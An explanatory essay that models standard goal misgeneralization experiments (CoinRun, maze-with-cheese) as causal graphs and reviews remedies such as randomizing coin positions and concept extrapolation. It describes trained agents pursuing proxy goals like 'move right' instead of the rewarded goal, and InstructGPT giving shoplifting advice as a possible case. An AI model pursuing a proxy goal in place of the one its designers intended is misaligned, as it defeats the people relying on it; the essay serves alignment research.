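# Causal graphs of the standard goal misgeneralization examples

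## Goal misgeneralization and how to draw it as a causal graph

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its designers rewarded the right one. In the best-known example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and when researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end. Checking the reward for mistakes doesn't reveal this kind of failure, because the reward is correct.

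Most known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization come from reinforcement learning. A program called the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network, and an episode is one run of the environment. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. In the games relevant here, another program, the level generator, lays out a new environment for each episode, so the agent trains on many different mazes or obstacle courses and cannot simply memorise one. At test time, researchers usually freeze the policy, so the agent no longer learns from the reward, and run it in environments that may come from a generator with different settings. They still record the reward to measure how well the agent does.

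The intended goal is what the designers want and what training correctly rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but not everywhere. The intended goal refers to a feature of the environment called the goal variable, and the proxy goal refers to a feature called the proxy variable. In the game above, the goal variable is the position of the coin and the proxy variable is the end of the level.

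### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, along with a formal definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and its behaviour is better explained as that of an agent than as that of a device. An agent acts to maximise some reward function, while a device follows a fixed rule for moving, without any purpose. The two explanations are compared using two probabilities for the path the policy followed. The first is the chance that an agent would take that path, averaged over many possible reward functions. The second is the chance that a device would take it, averaged over arbitrary rules. If the first is higher, the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

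Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld where every accessible square was a possible goal. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been in training, and they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started from a new place, and its probability was about 0.07. They acknowledge that the method does not scale, because in a large environment it is hard to choose sensible priors over goals and the calculation soon becomes intractable. For their video games, they showed only that a plausible proxy goal fits what the agent does.

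The definition also doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as low. A common measure is regret, the difference between the reward a policy gets and the reward the best possible policy would get. But a policy can fall well short of the best and still do some good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore sets the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. The choice is less pressing for games because one can compare the agent with a random policy or with one that ignores the goal object.

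*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure without reference to reinforcement learning and adds a condition. In the paper, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, with no further tuning, the behaviour can be viewed as carrying out that goal well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional.

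The added condition matters in some cases. Suppose the designers move the goal object behind a door that the agent never learned to open, and the agent walks competently to the object's old location. Its reward is low and its behaviour looks goal-directed, so the case meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the agent could not have reached the object. Their condition seems better for a causal reading. Without it, the low reward might be due to the agent's lack of ability, and we could infer little about what it was trying to reach.

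### A wrong reward and a lost skill

Two other failures can look much like goal misgeneralization from the outside. In one, the reward is wrong. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a person who rates a summary highly because it sounds credible, although it misses the key points. A system trained on such ratings learns to write credible-sounding summaries, and the fault is in the ratings. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the cases by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well on it while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly.

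Shah and colleagues draw the same contrast between incorrect feedback and underspecified feedback. Their toy case is an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer dislikes stops most, then night flights, then cost, with weights of −5, −3 and −1. In the training examples, every flight she turned down had a stop and the one she took did not. These examples are all correct, but while they show clearly that she dislikes stops, they show little about her other preferences. An assistant with weights of −5 for stops, +2 for night flights and +1 for cost would have made exactly the same choices. Given a new list of flights, it books her an expensive night flight.

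It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned the goal "be informative" from harmless questions and misgeneralized it. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers, so Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both failures can occur together, when a system is trained on an imperfect reward and then also generalizes badly. The failure is easier to identify in games such as the coin game, where the agent receives its reward if and only if it collects the coin.

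The other failure that can be mistaken for goal misgeneralization is a loss of skill. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent failed to generalize, but we can't attribute a goal to its behavior. A loss of skill is also less dangerous than goal misgeneralization, since an incompetent agent can cause accidents but cannot steer towards a bad outcome.

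Training with the correct reward can still produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal if few training levels penalize it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains this by dividing levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can lose more than a set amount of true reward. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, that loss is at most 0.01, so training that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best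 will accept this one. If nearly all levels in deployment are distinguishing, the same policy's average loss can be much larger.

This shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. Langosco and colleagues say it requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that stops matching the intended goal at test time, but they stress that these two conditions are not sufficient. The goal the agent learns also depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. They expect these biases to favour proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that yield reward more often.

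Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a setting in which the distribution of levels changes between training and deployment but the reward function stays the same. Their theorem uses only the share of levels in which the two goals diverge. Explaining why the goals coincided in training, or what made them diverge, requires a causal model.

### Structural causal models, with a barometer

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation, called a mechanism, that sets its value from its direct causes and may include chance. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, list the model's parts as the variables of interest, the outside sources of randomness, the equations, and the probabilities of the outside sources. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes.

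The barometer is a stock example in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses it too. With some made-up numbers, the mechanisms are:

- Air pressure is low on 30% of days and high on the rest.
- The needle falls exactly when the pressure is low.
- Rain comes with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is high.

The graph has two arrows:

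```
needle  <---  air pressure  --->  rain
```

Pressure is a common cause, or confounder, of the needle's movement and the rain. Neither of these affects the other, yet they go together. Someone who sees the needle fall can infer that the pressure is low, and so that the chance of rain is 0.8. Suppose instead that a child pushes the needle down by hand. The needle's position now carries no information about the pressure, and the chance of rain is what it is on any day:

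0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The push is an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as overriding the normal equation for one variable while leaving all the other equations unchanged. Its example involves a weaker correlation, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 if we see her eat a banana, but 0.26 if we make her eat one.

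Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, call an intervention hard if it fixes a variable at one value, and soft if it replaces the rule that determines the variable, possibly changing its direct causes. Fitting a loose needle that falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 20% of high-pressure days is a soft intervention on the needle. A stormier season, with low pressure on 60% of days, is a soft intervention on the pressure.

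These changes have very different effects on someone who relies on the barometer. Suppose two forecasters each score a point for every day they correctly predict whether it will rain. One predicts rain when the needle falls, while the other measures the pressure directly and predicts rain when it is low.

| Change | Chance of rain when the needle falls | Needle reader is right | Pressure reader is right |
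|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 87% | 87% |
| Needle pushed down every day | 0.31 | 31% | 87% |
| Low pressure on 60% of days | 0.80 | 84% | 84% |
| Loose needle | 0.56 | 74% | 87% |

Under normal conditions, nobody could tell the two apart from their forecasts. A stormier season changes the weather and lowers both scores a little, but it does not separate them either. Only a change to the needle's mechanism does. An out-of-distribution test of a policy therefore has to alter a mechanism that the link between the two variables depends on.

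In some of the standard cases, how useful a thing is depends on conditions that change. Such a condition is a moderator, a variable that changes how strongly one variable affects another. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on causal models gives the example of a gas grill in which the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, where the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise. Turning up the gas raises the flame only if someone presses the igniter. In the graph, the gas level and the igniter each have an arrow to the flame, and nothing marks one as moderating the other. A graph shows which variables depend on which but not how, so one has to look at the equation to identify a moderator.

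### The template

All of the standard cases fit roughly the same graph, with six variables:

```
level generator  --->  goal variable   --->  observation
level generator  --->  proxy variable  --->  observation
observation      --->  action          --->  reward
goal variable    --->  reward
```

The level generator takes the place of air pressure as the common cause. Its settings fix both the goal variable and the proxy variable for the episode. The agent receives an observation that reflects both, such as the picture on the screen, and its policy is the mechanism that determines its action from that observation. The reward depends on the action and the goal variable, and in the basic template no arrow runs from the proxy variable to the reward. An agent that pursues the proxy is therefore rewarded only as long as the generator keeps the two variables correlated.

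A real episode has many steps, but the template combines them into one. "Action" means everything the agent does in the episode, and "reward" means the episode's total reward. Richens and Everitt note that one can rewrite a multi-step decision problem this way, treating the choice of policy as a single decision and the discounted sum of rewards as a single outcome. The one-step version leaves out detail when the agent's early actions change what it encounters later. Such cases need extra variables, as do cases where a second character moves around the environment.

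A recent experiment with language models shows how to fill in the template. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) learned by reinforcement learning to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, the factual questions carried a text cue, a pair of empty answer tags, and typically called for a search, while the mathematics questions called for code. The kind of question is the goal variable, the cue is the proxy variable, and the makers of the training set played the role of the level generator. At test time, the researchers added the cue to the end of a mathematics question, and the agent turned to web search although the task still required code. This was an intervention on the proxy variable, since they changed the cue and left the question alone. *Spurious Tool Use* treats the result as a spurious correlation. It is debatable whether the agent misgeneralized a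 goal or just learned a bad habit in picking tools, but the graph is the same in both cases.

In this graph, the claim that the reward was correct means that the reward's mechanism, the rule that computes it from the action and the goal variable, is the one the designers want and is the same in training and at test. The coin is worth the same wherever it lies. The agent's earnings may still fall sharply, just as the needle reader's score fell from 87% to 31% under an unchanged scoring rule, but the cause is elsewhere in the graph. If the experimenters changed the reward rule as well, we could conclude nothing from a low score, because the agent would be facing a task it was never trained for. Richens and Everitt make this distinction between domain shifts, which change the environment, and task shifts, which change the objective.

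The policy also stays the same, at least where researchers freeze it before the test. Ward and colleagues draw an arrow from one mechanism to another when changing the first and retraining the system would alter the second. The policy therefore depends on the level generator, because training on different levels would have produced a different agent. But changing the levels at test time doesn't alter a frozen policy. Since the reward rule and the policy are both fixed, some other mechanism must account for the drop, most often the level generator.

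A reward rule can be right on every training level and wrong on unusual levels that training never reached. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, though they concede that real reward functions may be misspecified in such corner cases. This is of little concern in a game that rewards the program for touching a coin, but it would matter more for rewards that come from human judgement.

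### Reconstructed graphs and three questions

The causal graphs of the standard cases are reconstructions, because Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues describe environments and results but do not draw causal graphs. Where they give an equation for the environment, the graph can use it. Elsewhere the arrows are an interpretation of their prose, and another reader might draw some of them differently. The tutorial slides in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) are a precedent for the coin game. They show the distribution of coin positions, the reward function and the policy as separate mechanisms.

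Reconstructing the causal graph is easier for a game than in most of science, because the direction of the arrows doesn't have to be inferred from data. Records of a barometer's needle, air pressure and rain would not by themselves show that pressure is the common cause, since a chain from needle to pressure to rain can produce the same statistics. In a game, someone wrote the level generator, it runs before the agent moves, and we can read in its description what it places where. Only the policy wasn't written by hand, and the dispute is about what it responds to.

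Each case then faces three questions:

1. What tied the proxy variable to the goal variable in training?
2. Which mechanism changed at test?
3. Which rival explanations does that change leave standing?

The correlation between the intended goal and the proxy during training does not always come from a common cause, and it may be perfect or only strong. Some experimenters created the correlation on purpose to demonstrate the failure, and those cases are poor evidence of how often the failure would occur without such a setup.

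Ideally, only one mechanism changes when we test the second question, as with the pushed needle. Carey and colleagues suggest that real-world shifts often consist of changes to a few mechanisms. But an experimenter can accidentally change two things at once, making it unclear which one the agent reacted to. Some shifts are also not naturally described as interventions. Richens and Everitt mention shifts that add or remove variables, and shifts that come from selecting which cases enter the data.

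The original demonstrations answer the third question least completely. Suppose that whenever the needle falls, it stops over the word "Rain" on the dial. Pushing it down by hand shows that the forecaster does not go by the pressure, but not whether the forecaster watches the needle's position or reads the word under it, because the push changes both. In general, a test that changes one variable cannot distinguish the supposed proxy from features that still vary with it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be moving right or heading for the tall wall there, and moving the coin cannot show which.

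## CoinRun: the coin and the end of the level

The coin game described earlier is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge monsters and obstacles to reach the coin. Several groups have repeated the original experiment with changes to different parts of the game. Together, their results narrow down what the agent responds to.

### A game for measuring overfitting

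Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not trained on, rather than to study goal misgeneralization (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Most benchmarks of the time trained and tested agents on the same levels, so a good score could reflect memorised moves. CoinRun builds each level from a number called a seed, which gives a practically unlimited supply of levels, and some can be held back for testing. Each level has one of three difficulty settings, which influence the number and size of its sections and how often obstacles appear. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or uses up its 1,000 time steps.

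Agents trained on few levels overfit severely. After training on 100 levels, agents with the better of two standard networks solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, they solved about 98% of both the training levels and new ones.

An agent with that score has clearly learned to play, but it may not have learned to go for the coin. The held-back levels came from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right, so an agent that runs to the end of the level scores as well as one that looks for the coin, however many of these levels it plays.

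Recent work with CoinRun often varies something other than the coin's position. *ARROW* (2026) trains agents in turn on six versions of the game that differ only in backgrounds, artwork and camera. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for learning when to call on an expert, uses two difficulty settings. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) tries to predict from an agent's network weights how well it will generalize, and uses new seeds to generate unfamiliar levels. These changes can expose a lack of skill, but not a wrong goal as long as the coin stays at the end of the level.

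Cobbe and colleagues built one version, CoinRun-Platforms, in which running right is not enough. The level is larger and has several coins scattered over it, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them all. But an agent trained on the ordinary game would face several changes at once, including a new reward rule and an episode that continues after the first coin, so if it did badly, we could not tell which change was responsible.

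### How the coin and the end are tied together

Langosco and colleagues used the hard setting of a later version of CoinRun, from the Procgen suite of procedurally generated games. They trained each agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. Reaching the coin gave the agent 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else gave any reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent had no memory and chose each move from the current picture alone.

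Their description suggests this causal graph, which is a reconstruction:

```
level layout   --->  end of level  --->  coin position
end of level   --->  observation   --->  action
coin position  --->  observation
action         --->  reward
coin position  --->  reward
```

The general template has a level generator that sets the goal variable and the proxy variable separately. Here the end of the level has its own arrow to the coin, because the layout fixes where the level ends and the generator then puts the coin there. If C is the coin's horizontal position and E is the end of the level, the training mechanism for the coin is simply

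C := E

Levels differ in length, so C and E vary together from one level to the next. One could also draw them as separate effects of the layout. That would not affect an experiment that moves the coin, because the end of the level stays in place in either graph.

The agent also has little need to learn about the coin. Its view is centred on its own character, so on a long level the coin is off the screen until the agent gets near it. Until then, the agent has to go right whether it is looking for the coin or heading for the end. When the coin appears, it is still to the right. Because the coin is always in the same direction, even though its distance varies between levels, a policy can ignore where the coin is and respond only to the obstacles.

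Ending the episode at the coin removes another source of information. In training, the agent is never to the right of a coin, never stands at the end wall with the coin missing, and never has to turn back. The reward rule would still be correct in all these situations.

### Moving the coin and hiding it

For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the coin's mechanism with a new one:

C := a random accessible place in the level

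This is a soft intervention on the coin. The layout, the reward rule and the trained policy stay the same. The agent still avoided obstacles competently and usually ran on to the end of the level. In videos that Shah and colleagues published of their own version, the agent then stays there until time runs out and earns nothing, because arriving without the coin doesn't end the episode.

The score alone is a poor guide to this behaviour, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's way. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude baseline that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down.

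With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it may come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level they looked at, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin sits in full view behind it.

Comparing two different policies can't separate skill from interest in the coin. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the same agent with the coin visible and invisible. An invisible coin still gives the agent a reward when touched. In the graph, making the coin invisible deletes the arrow from the coin's position to the observation but leaves the arrow to the reward. If the agent's moves depend on seeing the coin, its score should fall. The two scores were nearly identical, which suggests that the agent was hitting coins by accident on its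 way to the end.

This was also a fairly independent replication. Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, gave their network a memory, and averaged results over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. An agent without memory could hardly go back for a coin that had left the screen, but theirs could in principle remember a coin it had passed, and it still went to the end of the level.

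Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even their agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed it somewhat less often than that. The agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin, or they may have underestimated how often a policy would hit the coin by accident. In either case, "ignores the coin" accurately describes most episodes but may be an overstatement for some agents.

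*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a behavioural definition of intention, under which an agent intended an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. The paper applies this to CoinRun by moving the coin directly in front of the agent, which guarantees that the agent gets it. The agent still heads for the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied positions does change its behaviour, so it did intend to get the coin. The full definition requires checking combinations of outcomes, which is infeasible in practice, so the test supports only the weaker conclusion that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy.

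CoinRun complicates this test because touching a coin ends the episode. If the coin is in the path, an agent running to the end of the level and an agent pursuing the coin both touch it and stop. Telling the two agents apart requires levels where the coin is above the path or behind the agent, so that collecting it takes a detour.

The failure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate recordings of expert play and gave each agent a written instruction to collect the coin. The coin was at the far right in every recording, and when the researchers moved it, these agents often failed to collect it. The instruction named the right goal, but it was the same in every episode, so an agent could imitate every recording without connecting the word "coin" to anything on the screen.

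### Through the end wall

Moving the coin can't show whether the agent is going right or heading for the tall wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. If the episodes are independent, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate of stopping below about 3/114, or 2.6%, with 95% confidence. They conclude that the policy's proxy goal is "move right" rather than "move to the wall".

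In the graph, this means splitting the end of the level into two variables, the wall and the direction toward it, and then changing what happens when the character runs into the wall. In training, the wall was solid and the coin was next to it, so going right always led to both.

One objection is that even an agent heading for the wall would have had no practice in stopping there, because the episode ended at the coin. A policy aimed at the wall and a policy aimed to the right could have taken the same actions on every training step. The experiment still shows that the agent doesn't stay at the wall once it can pass through it, so "move right" predicts its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the agent might be moving away from its starting point, which was always on the left. A mirror-image level would distinguish these two explanations, which the permeable wall doesn't.

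"Move right" is also an unusual proxy because it refers to the agent's own movement, whereas the end of the level and the wall are things the generator places. Langosco and colleagues call it a directional proxy. It needs no landmark, and because the coin was always in the same direction during training, a policy could adopt it without recognising any feature of the goal.

### What the critic learned

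The learning algorithm in these experiments, proximal policy optimization, trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy and chooses the moves. The critic estimates from the current picture how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if things went better than the critic estimated, and less likely if they went worse. After training, the critic doesn't affect the moves, but its estimates show which situations it learned to associate with reward.

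Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. In these images, a coin could appear early in the level or be missing from the end, so the two variables varied separately. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic, too, had learned a proxy.

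To find out what in the picture raised the estimate, the researchers mapped how strongly it depended on each pixel. The end wall showed up at least as clearly as the coin. They are cautious about these maps because the direction of an effect is often hard to interpret and the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

The permeable wall then showed that the critic and the actor had learned different proxies. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest around time step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor continued through the wall, away from the place the critic rated highest. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

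Adding the critic to the graph makes the relation clearer:

```
observation  --->  critic's estimate
observation  --->  action
```

At test time, the causal graph has no arrow from the critic's estimate to the action, so the two can be inconsistent even though the critic and the actor share most of their visual processing, with separate layers only on top. The estimate and the action were consistent in training because going right brought the agent to the wall, where the estimate was highest.

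The actor and critic plausibly differed because they had different tasks. To predict how close the reward is, the critic needs a sign that the end of the level is near, and the wall provides one. The actor only has to choose a move, and the best move was nearly always some way of going right. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases. They point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. Inspecting the critic therefore does not reliably show what the policy will do.

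### Whether the network represents the coin at all

If the coin has no influence on the agent's moves, the network might never register the coin, or it might register the coin but not use that information. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence on this while working on a remedy.

They trained one agent on the ordinary game and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. The ordinary agent then played the levels with randomly placed coins and could let the expert choose its next move. In the first experiments, it asked for help whenever it was uncertain which action to take, for example when no action had a high probability. This always worked better than playing without help. But the requests came mostly at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin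 appeared in the wrong place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

This fits the graph well. The agent chooses actions as confidently as before when the coin is misplaced, but it has never encountered the end wall without a coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two more programs, this time on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. The first received the raw picture and called the expert on 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the features from the second-to-last layer of the ordinary agent's network. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and tended to do so near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the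 agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all.

That may go too far. The second program did very well by asking near ledges, so it may not have needed to extract any trace of the coin from the features. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from those features would be a more direct test. The pixel maps of Langosco and colleagues, which occasionally highlighted the coin, are also some evidence against a complete absence of the coin, although they concern the critic and a different trained agent. It is safer to conclude that any information the network retains about the coin has little effect on the agent's behavior.

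### Putting random coins into training

Since the problem comes from the rule C := E, one remedy is to break that rule during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

It is surprising that so few levels are enough, because running right costs very little when only 2% of coins are displaced. Let q be the share of levels with random coins, and let h be the probability that an agent which always runs right hits a random coin by accident. Suppose for simplicity that this agent never dies. It then collects every coin in the ordinary levels and a fraction h of the coins in the others, so its average is

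(1 − q) + qh = 1 − q(1 − h)

An ideal coin-seeking agent collects one coin per level. The loss from running right is therefore q(1 − h). This is smaller than q, the general bound given earlier, because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident.

The value of h has to come from an experiment, and the nearest published figure is the 55.50% baseline from Armstrong and colleagues. The match is rough because their baseline moves right at random without using any observations. It can die or get stuck before it reaches a coin that a skilled runner would hit, but its random jumps may also take it onto ledges that a skilled runner skips. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their scores are quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. The trained agent's score of 59.13% could also serve as h if the agent ignores the coin completely. The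 best measurement would be a trained agent's score with the coin invisible.

Fortunately, the choice makes little difference:

| Share of levels with random coins (q) | Loss per level if h = 0.555 | Loss per level if h = 0.591 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.009 coins | 0.008 coins |
| 10% | 0.045 coins | 0.041 coins |
| 100% | 0.445 coins | 0.409 coins |

At 2%, an agent that always runs right loses about 0.009 of a coin per level, or 0.09 points out of 10. Dying in one extra level out of a hundred would lower the reward by about as much. The loss is also close to the ordinary variation between training runs. When Cobbe and colleagues trained five agents on 16,000 levels each, the share of new levels they solved had a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points. Anyone watching the average training reward could easily miss a difference of 0.09 points.

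But the learning algorithm gets rewards from individual episodes, not just the average. In a level with a randomly placed coin, running right loses an average of about 0.445 coins. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a very good agent needs between 50 and 500 time steps per level in the original game. If that roughly holds for the Procgen edition, 200 million steps make up between 400,000 and 4 million episodes. The 2% with randomly placed coins would be 8,000 to 80,000 episodes, and an agent that runs right would miss the coin in roughly 3,500 to 35,000 of them. Each miss loses a reward of 10 points, and a policy that goes for the coin can avoid nearly all of these misses.

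The small average loss shows that running right is close to the best policy, so training *could* settle on it. In the experiment it mostly didn't, given even a weak reason to prefer the coin. The bias towards running right seems to determine the outcome when the reward can't distinguish the two goals, but consistent evidence overcomes it. This result comes from one game and one algorithm, and the share of random coins needed may well differ elsewhere, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined in other environments. The timing of the evidence could matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found in maze experiments that goals learned early in training can persist after the agent moves on to a new one, so the same number of random coins might have less effect if they all came at the end.

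Shah and colleagues broke the rule differently, by varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level. An agent trained this way went for coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left of any coin it had seen in training.

Shah and colleagues describe this as mild diversity, and the distances are small, but displaced coins were common. The generator drew positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, at 80%, 90% or 100%. If each was equally likely, two thirds of the training levels had a coin short of the end. With the same h as before, an agent that ran right would lose about 0.3 of a coin per level, more than thirty times as much as in the 2% experiment, although h could well differ for coins so close to the end. Shah and colleagues therefore moved more coins than Langosco and colleagues did, but over shorter distances. Both changes gave the agent a reason to respond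 to the coin itself, and it learned to do so.

### Keeping two readings of the reward

Placing the coin randomly is a good remedy if the designers already suspect that its position is the problem. Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without that knowledge, using an algorithm for concept extrapolation (ACE). It looks for several possible interpretations of the reward and keeps them all under consideration until it can decide between them. The algorithm is proprietary, so the paper only outlines its steps.

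The agent first trains on ordinary levels, where it learns which situations bring a reward and which don't. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right and receiving no reward information, and stores the pictures from the first 50 time steps of each. The algorithm compares these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

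Armstrong and colleagues relate this to diversification methods, which train several models on the same data and push them to rely on different features. C and E were always equal in the ordinary levels, so those levels could not be used to distinguish the two candidates. The new pictures showed that the coin could be somewhere other than the end of the level, but they came without rewards, so they could not be used to tell which one mattered.

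The agent can deal with the remaining uncertainty in two ways. A "prudent" version maximises the average of the two candidate rewards. The other version shows a person two pictures, each typical of a high score on one candidate, and the person gives it one bit of information by picking the picture that represents success. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

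| Policy | What it received from levels with random coins | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Pictures without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Pictures without rewards and one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. They get this by subtracting the baseline from both scores, which leaves 16.20 percentage points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard agent. The ACE agent collected 12.57 percentage points more of the coins than the standard agent and still missed more than a quarter of them. They give no score for an agent trained on random coins with the true reward, so it is hard to say how many of the missed coins an agent could realistically have collected. The change in behaviour is clearer.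 In the level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall, the ACE agent turns back and takes the coin.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the ACE agent trained on levels with a displaced coin, while the standard agent first saw such levels in its test. The designers still have to notice that conditions have changed and collect pictures from the new conditions. A person also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a coin but would be harder for a less visible goal.

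The ACE result is also some evidence that CoinRun meets the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that a little tuning be enough to make the agent perform the intended task. The extra 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the 200 million that Armstrong and colleagues used for the standard agent. If the ACE agent's initial training was similar, it needed very little more practice to start collecting displaced coins. In that case, it probably had the necessary skills already, and the standard agent's low score was probably not due to a lack of ability.

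Kim and colleagues got the missing information from CLIP, a model trained on images and text from outside the game. They used CLIP to score how well each picture from the game matched the instruction to collect the coin, and gave their agent this score at every step as an estimate of how much of the task remained. After CLIP was further trained on the expert recordings, the score rose as the character approached the coin, wherever the coin was. Unlike the fixed instruction, the score therefore varied with the coin's position at test time, and agents that used it collected displaced coins more often than agents that had only the text.

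## Two mazes: a fixed corner and an object with two features

In CoinRun, the coin was always to the right during training, so an agent could collect it nearly every time without looking for it. Langosco and colleagues also tested agents in two versions of a maze game, where walls and dead ends mean that no single direction always works. In the first version, the goal object was always in the same corner. In the second, it could be anywhere but was always a yellow line, so an agent could recognise it by its colour or shape.

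### Cheese in the corner

The original game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open squares. It then puts a piece of cheese on a random open square, and a mouse earns 10 points for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, an idea they took from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The causal graph, again a reconstruction, looks much like the one for CoinRun:

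```
maze size        --->  corner       --->  cheese position
corner           --->  observation  --->  action
cheese position  --->  observation
action           --->  reward
cheese position  --->  reward
```

If G is the position of the cheese and K is the position of the corner, the training mechanism is

G := K

and the test replaces it with

G := a random open square

This is a soft intervention on the goal variable, as in CoinRun, and it doesn't change the other mechanisms. The mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

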